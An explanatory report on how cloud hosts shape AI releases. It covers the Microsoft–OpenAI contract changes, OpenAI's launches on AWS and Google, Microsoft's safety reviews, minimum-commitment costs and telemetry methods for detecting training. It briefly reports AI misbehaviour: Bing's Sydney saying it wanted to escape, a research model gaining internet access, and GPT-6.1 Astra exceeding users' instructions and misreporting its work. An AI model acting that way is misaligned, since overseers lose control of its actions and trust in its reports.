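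The companies dropped this arrangement the following April, which probably prevented a dispute. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, with billions of dollars at stake for both companies.

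Microsoft's licence also gave it rights to OpenAI's confidential research, including models that OpenAI intended only for internal use. These rights lasted until 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI could therefore decide not to release a model and still owe Microsoft some rights to it, though Microsoft did not claim a right to release such a model itself.

### The dispute over stateless calls

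In February 2026, OpenAI made a deal with Amazon that was hard to reconcile with the October rules. Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to spend $100 billion with AWS over eight years, on top of an existing $38 billion agreement. AWS would also become the exclusive third-party cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses to build and run AI *agents*, programs that use a model to carry out tasks in many steps. The Next Web noted the tension with Azure's exclusive rights, which were still in force.

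OpenAI and Amazon planned to offer a stateful service on AWS, meaning one that keeps information between requests. Microsoft insisted that stateless API calls, which keep none, stay on Azure.

A stateless service keeps nothing between requests, so when a user asks a follow-up question, the customer's program must send the whole conversation again. After nine exchanges of 500 tokens each, the tenth request contains 4,500 tokens of old conversation as well as the new question. Developers have built many chatbots this way.

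A stateful service stores the conversation for the customer, and may also store files, permissions and a list of unfinished tasks. The customer's program sends only the new question and an identifier, and the service looks up the rest. Amazon and OpenAI called their version the Stateful Runtime Environment. According to SiliconANGLE, it was meant to help businesses manage the data that agents use and make sure the agents follow company security policies.

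Stateful and stateless services are hard to tell apart because the model does much the same work in both. In a stateful service, software outside the model stores the earlier conversation and feeds it to the model with the new question. The model's weights don't change. An agent that checks 500 invoices might call the model thousands of times, and an engineer could reasonably describe each of those calls as stateless.

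This left at least two ways to apply Microsoft's position. If every call to the model counted separately, an agent on AWS would have to send each step of its work to Azure, so Amazon would be selling a service that ran largely on its competitor's machines. If the agent's memory made the whole service stateful, everything could run on AWS, but a customer could ask the service a single question, ignore its memory, and get almost what the API provided. Azure would formally keep its exclusive right, but that right would lose much of its value.

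The October terms did not clearly favour either company. OpenAI could argue that Frontier was not an API product and could therefore run anywhere. Microsoft could answer that OpenAI and Amazon had jointly built an API product, which had to run on Azure. Even Anthony Liguori, a senior AWS engineer, described the February plan as centred on "the SRE APIs", meaning those of the Stateful Runtime Environment, in an interview in VentureBeat's *Amazon’s OpenAI gambit signals a new phase in the cloud wars*.

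Microsoft's worry that the AWS plan could breach its contract set off the renegotiation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Sam Altman and Satya Nadella reportedly worked out the changes personally over several weeks. The Decoder took this account from The Information, a technology news site. The companies' announcement mentioned flexibility and certainty but no dispute.

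The contract of 27 April 2026 removed the restriction on the API. OpenAI could now serve all its products on any cloud, so nobody had to decide whether a call was stateless. The next day, OpenAI's latest models went into limited preview on Amazon Bedrock. Liguori pointed out that customers could also use them through the ordinary stateless APIs, which the February plan had not included.

One day is far too short to put a large model on a new cloud, so OpenAI and AWS must have prepared before the contract changed. The case is unusually good evidence about the effect of a contract term because the models existed, AWS wanted to sell them, and the engineering was well advanced, but the models did not appear on Bedrock until Microsoft gave up its exclusive right. Nobody has published the date on which AWS was first ready, so the delay could have been months or less than a week.

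### What Microsoft kept

In return for its permission, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from OpenAI's models, under terms that Microsoft announced in April. That share had been 20%, according to The Decoder. OpenAI will still pay Microsoft a share of its own revenue until 2030, up to an undisclosed cap. Microsoft also kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, although OpenAI can now license them to others too.

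OpenAI therefore negotiated its way out of exclusivity. The companies changed several terms at once, so the API restriction can't be priced on its own. But in terms of the bargaining model, Microsoft had something OpenAI needed, the right to keep the API off other clouds, and gave it up in a deal that also improved Microsoft's finances. Investors thought Microsoft had lost more than it gained, at least that day, when its shares fell by about 3%.

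The table compares the rules before and after, going by the companies' announcements.

| Kind of release | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models through the API | Azure only | Any cloud, but Azure first |
| API products built with another company | Azure only | Any cloud, but Azure first |
| Apps and other non-API products | Any cloud | Any cloud, but Azure first |
| API for US national security customers | Any cloud | Any cloud, but Azure first |
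| Open-weight models | Allowed if they met capability criteria | No change announced |

Taken literally, the new rule applies to every OpenAI product, including those that OpenAI could already put on any cloud. For these, the April contract may be slightly stricter than the previous one. Or OpenAI may have already promised to launch them on Azure first, and the companies hadn't mentioned it. The Next Web wrote that products would "continue" to ship first on Azure, which fits the second explanation.

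Azure must get each product before other clouds do, with an oddly worded exception for cases where Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Microsoft and OpenAI both published this wording, so it is unlikely to be one company's typing error. The Next Web changed "and" to "or" in its report, which would make either condition enough for the exception to apply.

Because the wording uses "and" rather than "or", OpenAI can take a new product elsewhere only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling to support it. If Microsoft wanted to support the product but couldn't yet, OpenAI would apparently have to wait while Microsoft built what was missing. If Microsoft could support the product but refused, OpenAI would still be required to launch it first on Azure. OpenAI's lawyers seem unlikely to have agreed to that, and the full contract probably defines the exception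 more carefully and sets a time limit. On the published wording, though, a delay while Microsoft catches up is quite plausible.

OpenAI's promise to Amazon also limits where it can sell. If AWS is still the exclusive third-party distributor of Frontier, Google and Oracle can't distribute it, even if Microsoft would allow it. OpenAI could perhaps still meet its duty to ship first on Azure by running Frontier there and selling it directly, since AWS's exclusive right applies only to distribution by other companies. OpenAI got out of one exclusive arrangement partly to honour another, though the new one seems to cover only one product.

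### What reached Amazon and Google by December 2026

Amazon (2026) keeps a dated log of OpenAI's launches on Bedrock up to September. The table adds Google's preview and the position that OpenAI (2026) announced on 1 December. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and Managed Agents is a Bedrock service for building agents that remember their work between sessions.

| Date in 2026 | Cloud | What arrived | Who could use it |
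|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April | AWS | OpenAI's latest models, Codex, Managed Agents | Limited preview |
| June | AWS | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Codex | All customers |
| 9 July | AWS | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | All customers |
| 11 August | AWS | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for cyber defence | Approved customers |
| 8 September | AWS | GPT-6 Astra | All customers |
| 21 October | Google Cloud | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Private preview |
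| 1 December | AWS | GPT-6 Cyber | Approved customers |

The stateful product at the centre of the dispute has been the slowest to arrive. Managed Agents, which seems to have grown out of the February plan, was still in public preview on 1 December. The ordinary API, which Microsoft had fought to keep, reached all AWS customers in June. OpenAI reported that its models had since grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's, but gave no figures. Amazon's log doesn't list Frontier.

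The launch of GPT-6 Astra is the best available test of how much "first on Azure" means. OpenAI launched Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to API customers "in the coming days". Microsoft began its rollout through a limited-access programme on Foundry. At the launch, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that wider availability would follow through OpenAI and AWS. Astra was open to all Bedrock customers on 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

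Azure therefore had Astra at most five days before AWS, unless Microsoft began selling it before OpenAI's own launch. That lead may have covered only limited access, because it isn't clear when Astra became available to all Azure customers. Microsoft's lead had once been indefinite, because AWS couldn't sell OpenAI's API at all. A lead of a few days matters much less to a business choosing a cloud, although it might matter to a developer racing a competitor to launch.

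OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios. Stargate is OpenAI's own data-centre project with partners such as Oracle, so Microsoft could have the first right to sell a model that OpenAI had trained outside Microsoft's cloud. In 2019, a single exclusive deal gave Microsoft the rights to host both OpenAI's training and its sales. By 2026, the companies had separated those rights almost completely.

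The April contract removed Microsoft's restriction for AWS and Google on the same day. AWS had a preview one day later, but Google took 177 days and received Astra six weeks after AWS had made it available to everyone. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) described Google's offer as a private preview.

Microsoft's contract can't explain this difference. Amazon had invested in OpenAI and had been preparing a joint product since February, while Google had to begin later and competes with OpenAI through Gemini. OpenAI might also have preferred to make one new cloud work properly before adding another. There is no public evidence that Google deliberately delayed the release, and it had a reason not to. Mike Leone, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Fried that many Google Cloud customers wanted OpenAI's models without moving their data. The agreement also covers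 Codex and brings OpenAI's models into Antigravity, Google's own tool for writing software, which Google is unlikely to have offered if it only wanted to obstruct OpenAI.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 10 June that customers could now pay with Oracle credits. This didn't necessarily move any model onto Oracle's machines, so it is weaker evidence of where OpenAI was free to run its models than the Bedrock launches are.

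### Could these terms stop a release altogether?

The contract terms above had documented effects on where OpenAI could offer its models and in what form, but none is known to have kept a finished model from the public. From 2019 to 2026, while Microsoft held exclusive rights of some kind, OpenAI repeatedly released models through its own API and apps. A bank that used AWS could get them only by opening an account with OpenAI or Microsoft.

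A host might still have a veto over releases that the announcements leave out. The best check is the FTC staff's account, because the staff had access to private agreements and internal documents. They described exclusivity, parity, consultation and notice terms, but nothing in the published text amounts to a right to forbid a release. This is fairly good evidence against a general veto in the three partnerships as they stood in 2024, but it isn't conclusive because the FTC redacted so much, including the subject on which one host had "input".

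Some of these terms could let a host block a release by refusing to cooperate. Under a strict parity clause, if the host never put a new model on its platform, the developer could not launch it alone either. Under full exclusivity, OpenAI could not have taken a model to another cloud if Microsoft had declined to supply the machines. In both cases, the developer could argue strongly that the host had broken the spirit of the contract, and perhaps its wording. Even if the developer won in court, it might lose several months, which is a long time when moving to another host is slow and costly. There is no public record of such a refusal. Microsoft and OpenAI also jointly reviewed some models for safety, but that influence is different from a commercial right over where a model is sold.

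The rule on open-weight models comes closest to directly controlling release. If a model did not meet the capability criteria in the October 2025 contract, OpenAI could not publish its weights anywhere. It could still sell access through its API, so the rule limited the form of the release. But API access is a poor substitute for researchers who want to run a model privately or study its weights.

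Even here, the practical effect is uncertain, because OpenAI had already published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, and Google Cloud was offering them before the October contract. On core reasoning tests, the larger one performed nearly as well as o4-mini, which OpenAI was then selling through its API. Either the earlier contract allowed the release or Microsoft had agreed to it separately. OpenAI released both models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, run and sell them, so Azure's exclusive right to the API could not prevent other cloud companies from offering them.

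## Do hosts slow releases down or speed them up?

Hosts have done both, mostly through services they run themselves. Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February 2023, before OpenAI released the model under its own name. In 2025, Microsoft kept xAI's Grok 4 from most Azure customers while testing the model. The evidence for both cases is good, but there is much less evidence that a host has changed the date of a developer's own launch. There is even less about the indirect pressure on a developer that owes a host billions of dollars whether or not it uses the computing capacity.

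### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft (2023), in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, described the joint Deployment Safety Board it set up with OpenAI to review models before release. The companies established the board's procedures in 2021, before any law required such reviews.

The board had to review only models that crossed capability thresholds the companies had agreed on, and the review had to come before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment presumably meant building the model into another product, such as a search engine, so the rule applied to Microsoft's launches as well as OpenAI's.

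Staff from both companies prepared documents for the board showing how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The evidence included *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and sometimes evaluations by outsiders. The board reviewed several frontier models this way, including GPT-4. Microsoft alone then reviewed the finished product, because filters and other safeguards outside the model also affect what users see.

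Microsoft's description of the process leaves out who sat on the board, how it made decisions and whether either company could overrule it. It also gives no example of a model the board delayed. Either company could have blocked the other's releases on safety grounds if both had to agree, but not if the board only gave advice.

It is unclear whether the board still operates. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) leaves the final decision on deploying Microsoft's own most advanced models to the company's executive officers. It does not mention the board, but this is weak evidence that the board has closed, because the board existed to review OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) states that the company's own review system covered nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. That total doesn't show how many launches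 the reviewers delayed.

A joint board would be more awkward now than in 2021 because AWS and Google Cloud also sell OpenAI's models. If Microsoft could still block a first release, it could keep a new model off its competitors' clouds too.

### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz give the fullest account in a New Yorker investigation published on 7 April, which drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam summarised it in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft first denied the story and later confirmed it, so the basic facts are fairly secure. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's board of directors about the missing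 approval.

Fortune (2023) reported that a user in India had received disturbing replies from Bing's chatbot in November 2022, three months before the public launch. This is weak evidence about GPT-4, because an older model could have written the replies. According to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*, Microsoft said in 2023 that it had been testing chat features in India since late 2020, using earlier models.

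Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider article reposted by Sarkari Forms, she said that Altman had wrongly claimed legal advice that GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety-board review before its launch in India. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, covered the same day in court and reported the GPT-4 Turbo allegation without mentioning India. GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023, about a year after the Bing test, so the Business Insider article has probably merged two incidents. The Turbo allegation concerns OpenAI's own conduct, so only the Bing test is evidence about a host.

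Microsoft held a licence to OpenAI's technology, and a few of its teams had access to the weights, according to Lokmat Times, which carried an agency summary of a Wall Street Journal article. This let Microsoft run the test, whereas a host that only rented out machines would have had to take the model without permission. The board's rules therefore worked only if Microsoft chose to follow them, at least for a test that OpenAI could not stop from its own servers.

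### The Bing launch, February 2023

Microsoft opened its new Bing, which included a chatbot, to a limited group of users in February 2023. Microsoft (2023) confirmed in its guide to the product that the new Bing ran partly on GPT-4. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 under its own name until 14 March, so the public first used the model, outside tests, in a host's product.

OpenAI had reportedly urged Microsoft to go slower. This is weaker evidence than the launch itself, because the Wall Street Journal relied on unnamed people and Lokmat Times only repeats its account. But the report is consistent with what happened next. In a long conversation with New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, the chatbot called itself Sydney, wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine, and said it loved him. The newspaper put the exchange on its front page, and both companies hurried to reassure the public.

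Microsoft says it had prepared carefully. It red-teamed the model with OpenAI, ran many more rounds of tests on the chatbot, and chose a limited launch so that it could fix problems before more people had access. It also limited the number of messages in a session, because the chatbot's behaviour tended to drift in long conversations. Microsoft doesn't separate the safeguards it had at launch from those it added afterwards, so its list doesn't show whether the launch was premature. Microsoft also doesn't say when the Deployment Safety Board reviewed GPT-4.

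Microsoft released a product built on GPT-4 earlier than OpenAI reportedly wanted. It apparently didn't need to threaten OpenAI, because it had the model, the machines and its own search engine. This doesn't show that Microsoft also made OpenAI release GPT-4 sooner. OpenAI may have planned a March launch all along, and it had shown little reluctance to release products when it launched ChatGPT on its own initiative the previous November.

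### Grok 4 on Azure

Two years later, Microsoft was the more cautious company. xAI introduced Grok 4 in July 2025, days after its Grok chatbot had posted pro-Hitler messages on X. Microsoft usually offers new OpenAI models on Azure as soon as OpenAI releases them, but it announced no date for Grok 4, according to Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025). Its red team tested the model throughout July, and one unnamed source called some early results "very ugly". On 8 August, Microsoft was still preparing a private preview for selected customers instead of a general launch.

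Microsoft later opened Grok 4 to all Azure customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*. Microsoft's announcement, *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*, describes a month of safety work with xAI, a series of tests, and a content filter that is on by default. In the same announcement, Microsoft warned customers that Grok 4 was "not a deploy and forget model".

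Microsoft did not publicly attribute the delay to the test results. Private previews are common, and Google used one for OpenAI's models without any known safety problem. But Microsoft's normal practice with OpenAI, the timing and the month of safety work all suggest that the test results caused the delay. This is the best-documented case of a host delaying another developer's model after testing it.

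The delay affected *where* customers could get Grok 4. xAI had trained the model on its own Colossus computers and sold it directly, so Azure was an extra sales channel. A developer that depended on Microsoft for all its computing power would have had much more to lose from a bad test result.

Microsoft also sells Grok in a modified form. Its catalogue page for the model, *Grok 4.2 Reasoning* (2026), includes a warning that Grok 4.1 was "less aligned" than the other models Microsoft had evaluated and sold directly through Azure. Grok 4.1 was more likely to produce harmful content and did worse on tests of resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Microsoft therefore adds a set of instructions, called a safety prompt, to each customer's request, and customers can't turn it off. The warning names 4.1 but appears on the page for 4.2, so Microsoft may have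 copied it from the earlier version's page.

A business that calls Grok through Azure may therefore get different answers than one that calls xAI directly. Microsoft similarly turned on its content filter by default for Meta's Llama 2 in 2023. Meta had already published Llama 2's weights, so anyone who disliked the filter could run the model elsewhere.

### Do hosts' safety rules cover other companies' models?

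A host's published safety framework may not apply to most of the models it sells. Under its framework, Microsoft tracks five dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and rates some of them from low to critical. If a model's risk is high or critical, Microsoft must reduce it to medium or low before deployment. If it can't, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment until it can.

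These rules apply to other developers' models when Microsoft *substantially fine-tunes* them, meaning that it trains the finished model further, using more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For the model with 400 billion weights in the first section, which took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold would be 1.2 × 10²⁵. When Microsoft doesn't know how much computing the developer used, it sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Putting an unmodified Claude or GPT model on Azure involves no fine-tuning.

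The framework also covers any model "in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws". That wording could include hosted models if read alone, but it probably doesn't, because Microsoft says elsewhere in the document that the framework governs its "first party" development.

Other checks do cover hosted models. Microsoft reviewed every flagship model it added to its Azure OpenAI Service, according to Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). It also scans the most prominent models in its catalogue for malware, backdoors and tampering, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*. Those scans are meant to catch model files that could attack the host's computers, so they wouldn't detect whether a model gives good advice on making a weapon.

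Microsoft's tests of Grok went further than a malware scan. Its framework commits it to pause its own models at a stated level of risk, but it has more discretion over a model from xAI or OpenAI. Discretion gives a host more leverage than a fixed rule would, because the developer can't know in advance which test result will delay its launch. All this evidence concerns Microsoft. Amazon's and Google's rules for accepting other developers' models may be stricter or looser.

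Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for compute providers and platform operators to use the safeguards they control, and for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. If governments agreed, a host would have a legal reason to hold back a model that failed. Microsoft would also be helping to enforce rules against developers whose models compete with its own.

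### How a minimum commitment raises the cost of waiting

A minimum commitment can pressure a developer even if nobody at the host asks it to hurry. Suppose the developer has committed to rent capacity for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, and leaves all of it idle for six weeks. The idle time costs $15 billion × 42/365, or about $1.7 billion. If the developer paid only for what it used, it could do the same work six weeks later, and the pause would add nothing to its bill.

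A later launch has its own cost in lost sales and lost ground to competitors, with or without a commitment. Call that cost D. Let C be the rent owed during the pause, and r the share of the machines' value that the developer recovers by using them for something else. Then:

**cost of pausing = D + (1 − r)C**

With C at $1.7 billion, a developer that finds no other use for the machines loses the full amount on top of D. If it recovers half their value, it loses about $860 million, and if it recovers 90%, about $170 million.

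The main disagreement is therefore over the size of r. Machines intended for training can also serve customers or run smaller experiments, and a developer that has been short of capacity may have plenty of both kinds of work waiting. On this view, pausing the training of one large model wastes very little capacity.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that customers alone could not fill the gap. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, against $2.4 billion on serving customers. If capacity roughly follows spending, switching a quarter of the research machines to serving customers would double the capacity for customers.

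Demand probably can't double in six weeks. Mowshowitz puts the growth in Anthropic's revenue at 45% over the third quarter, or about 20% every six weeks. Serving 20% more customers would use about 5% of the research capacity, though Anthropic could have used more if it had been turning customers away for lack of machines. The rest would have to go to other research, which is useful but hard to value. Delaying one large training run would also free only part of the research machines.

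The commitments may put more pressure on releases than on training. Kahn notes that Anthropic owes its hosts much of the money regardless of use, while many of its customers can cut their spending or leave with little notice. The company told prospective investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and an impressive new model is one of the best ways to do that. But a prospectus has to list the company's risks, so the statement isn't evidence that Anthropic has ever launched a model early to pay a host.

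Anthropic can also afford to wait for a while. By Mowshowitz's count, it had about $131 billion on hand, so a wasted $1.7 billion would be a little over 1% of its cash. The same cost could force a decision at a smaller developer, or at Anthropic after a year or two of weak sales.

### The pauses of 2026

Both leading developers have now paused some of their most important work despite these costs. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. At the invented rental rate above, 11 wholly idle days would have cost about $450 million. OpenAI's real cost was probably quite different, since it depends on how many machines the pause affected and what other work they could do.

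Dario Amodei announced the longer delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continued, so some of Anthropic's machines would stay in use. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the company's prospectus as a sign that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Anthropic's commitments to hosts evidently did not prevent a delay of this length, although they may have discouraged a longer one.

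The developers attributed these pauses to their own safety and security concerns. They could have consulted a host privately, or a host could have objected, without either announcement mentioning it. But a host that only rents out machines has little financial reason to object to a pause in training, since it gets paid anyway under a minimum commitment.

A host that resells the developer's models has more to lose when the developer holds one back. Amodei also said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which leaves Amazon, Google and Microsoft without new Claude models of that class to sell to most of their customers. They can still sell existing models, so their losses depend on whether customers wait or switch to a competitor.

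OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a more direct test of who decides on a release. *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Release After Safety Concerns* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the launch in September after tests showed that the model could go beyond users' instructions and report its work inaccurately. Microsoft had the right to get OpenAI's products before other clouds, but that right did not oblige OpenAI to ship a model it had decided to withhold.

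## What can a host see of a developer's work?

A cloud host can learn a good deal about an unreleased model without opening the developer's files. It bills for the chips, supplies their electricity and carries the traffic between them, so it could tell that a large model was in training, roughly how much computing had gone into it, and perhaps that a launch was near. It could not have learned from this information that GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond users' instructions, which OpenAI discovered by testing the model.

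A host often has the technical means to read much more than its contract allows, though its staff may not look at everything the contract permits. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments could use hosts to check on AI developers, and examines what hosts collect to support that argument. It draws on the privacy policies of large and small hosts and on six interviews with commercial providers. The first three rows of the table follow its account, and hosts may have changed their terms since.

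| Layer | What the host can technically read | What its terms usually allow | What hosts say or are known to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and identity | Names, payments, chips rented, hours used | Collection for billing, fraud checks and legal duties | Collect all of it routinely |
| Chip and network readings | Power draw, chip activity, volume of traffic | Collection for maintenance and planning | Collect readings for whole clusters; some also collect them for single chips |
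| Stored files and weights | File sizes and times; contents too, unless the developer has locked the host out | Access with permission, for essential maintenance or under a legal order | Say that they audit staff access |
| Prompts and outputs on a managed platform | Contents, because the host runs the software | Depends on the product and the customer's agreement | Varies; some filter the text automatically |

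### Billing and identity records

To bill a customer, a host must know who the customer is, which chips it rented and for how long. Hosts keep names, payment details and internet addresses, and record when and where a customer's staff log in. They use these records for billing, marketing and detecting fraud, and share some of them with other companies or with governments that have a legal right to them. A customer can fake some of its identity details, but it can hardly falsify the number of machines it rents, because the host supplies them.

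Microsoft and Amazon already know who OpenAI and Anthropic are, so they learn more from what these customers order. A customer that reserves 20,000 connected chips for two months is probably training a large model, because inference doesn't need so many chips working together. A customer that suddenly asks for capacity in a dozen regions may be preparing to launch a model. Hosts also measure the data entering and leaving a cluster, which helps them tell whether machines elsewhere are working on the same job.

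These are only guesses, since a developer can order a cluster for one job and use it for another. When a developer uses several clouds, each host sees only its own part of the work.

### Readings from chips and networks

*Telemetry* consists of routine machine readings such as power draw, memory use and network traffic. Hosts collect it to find faulty parts and to plan electricity and cooling. In the interviews, hosts often said they also used it to understand what customers were running, so that they could improve the service.

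A large training run has a recognisable pattern. Thousands of chips stay busy at a fairly constant rate, exchange data with each other in regular bursts and communicate little with the internet. A chatbot service constantly receives requests from the internet, and its workload rises and falls with the number of users.

Training also takes about three times as much computing per token as inference. By the usual rule of thumb, training uses six operations per weight for each token, of which two run the text through the model and four calculate how to adjust the weights, while inference needs only the first two.

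Heim and colleagues argued that hosts could use these ordinary records to tell large-scale training from inference without seeing code or data. They cited research on more than 3,000 jobs at MIT, in which software told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. But researchers in this field had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on a few types of machine. Heim and colleagues also warned that a 5% error rate might be too high if a host had to report its customers to a regulator.

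A host can't tell from the same records what data a developer used for training, because a chip draws much the same power whether the text it is processing comes from licensed books or pirated ones. It also can't tell whether the developer ran a particular safety evaluation, or whether the model passed. Testers send the model prompts and examine its answers, so the chips do the same kind of work as when the model serves customers. A host might notice a burst of inference before a launch, but it couldn't tell whether the developer was looking for dangerous capabilities or measuring the model's speed.

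Some hosts, such as companies that lease out space in their data centres, see even less. They often know little about power use in each rack or server, according to Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*. A hyperscaler that owns the chips and runs the network can see much more.

### Estimating the computation in a training run

A host can estimate how much computing a customer has used with a short formula:

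**operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40% utilisation for 52 days, or about 4.5 million seconds. Then:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (4.5 × 10⁶) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is the same total as for the model in the first section, which had 400 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The developer can calculate it from the weights and tokens, while the host can estimate it from the invoice by guessing only the utilisation. A guess of 30% would give 2.7 × 10²⁵, and a guess of 50% would give 4.5 × 10²⁵.

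Heim and colleagues call this a *theoretical* estimate. A host can improve on it with an *empirical* one, which replaces the guess with measurements. Built-in counters record how many instructions a chip has executed, and the flow of data in and out of its memory is a similar indicator. Power draw is a cruder guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

Even a careful estimate is rough. Heim and colleagues estimate that 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% utilisation would perform 10²⁶ operations, but the formula gives about 1.6 × 10²⁶ if each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. The peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a host that assumed the wrong format could be off by a factor of two.

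The total also covers everything the customer ran. The 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations could have gone into one large model or a hundred small experiments, so the figure is an upper limit on the size of any single run. Even if it was a single run, the host would know only the product of weights and tokens. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 30 trillion tokens would need the same amount of computing.

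### How reliably can software recognise training?

The best recent test used only readings that Nvidia chips already provide. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) recorded nine of these readings once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip was. It covered about 1,400 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Some runs trained AI models, some used finished models, and others did unrelated work such as scientific simulation or video processing. The researchers then built a program that labelled each stretch of readings as training or not.

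The program was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training (its *recall*) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty.

These rates sound good enough for a host to rely on, but their value depends on how common training is. Suppose a host runs 1,000 jobs and 10 of them are training. The program would catch about 10 of the 10. It would also flag 3.06% of the other 990, which is about 30 jobs. Only a quarter of its 40 warnings would be right. If p is the share of jobs that are training, the general rule is:

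**share of warnings that are right = (recall × p) ÷ (recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p))**

In the study, more than 97% of the program's warnings were right, mainly because about 62% of the runs were training. A real cloud also serves banks, shops and film studios, so training would make up a much smaller share of its runs, and a smaller share of the warnings would be right.

A host could reduce this problem by checking only its largest customers. If half of the customers with more than 10,000 connected chips were training models, p would be 50% and about 97% of the warnings would be right. The study's error rates apply to 30-second stretches of readings, not whole jobs, so the example with 1,000 jobs is a simplification. A host could average out random mistakes over several days, but it would still misclassify a job that consistently looked like training, such as a simulation that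 kept every chip equally busy.

Rahman and Tajdari also used at most eight chips at a time, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. Their whole project took about 117 chip-hours, which a cluster of 20,000 chips would use in 21 seconds. Larger runs may well be easier to recognise, because the traffic between chips provides extra evidence, but the published results don't show how well the program would work on a real frontier cluster.

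The study assumes that a cloud customer doesn't control the host's operating system, where the readings come from. A developer that rents whole machines may control more of the software, so the host might need the developer's permission to collect all nine readings. Without that permission, the host may have to rely on power and network data.

A host would learn little from using such a program on OpenAI or Anthropic, since both openly train models on hosts' machines. The host could see roughly when one training run ended and another began, but it would get better information by asking. The program would be more useful for spotting an unfamiliar customer that was training a large model without saying so. Rahman and Tajdari expect hosts to set the program to give fewer warnings than a regulator would want, to avoid bothering legitimate customers.

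### Detecting training from a building's power draw

A meter on a data centre's main electricity supply might be enough to detect training, without readings from the chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea in October. In each training step, which takes about a second, the chips draw high power while they calculate and less while they exchange results. Thousands of chips do this together, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls with them.

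The rhythm isn't perfectly regular, because each step has to wait for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network gets congested. So the researchers adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency drifts. With five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96% of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second.

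With a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute period, a building that did nothing but inference would set off about three false alarms over the 288 periods in a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also looked at combining a day's readings, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for each run.

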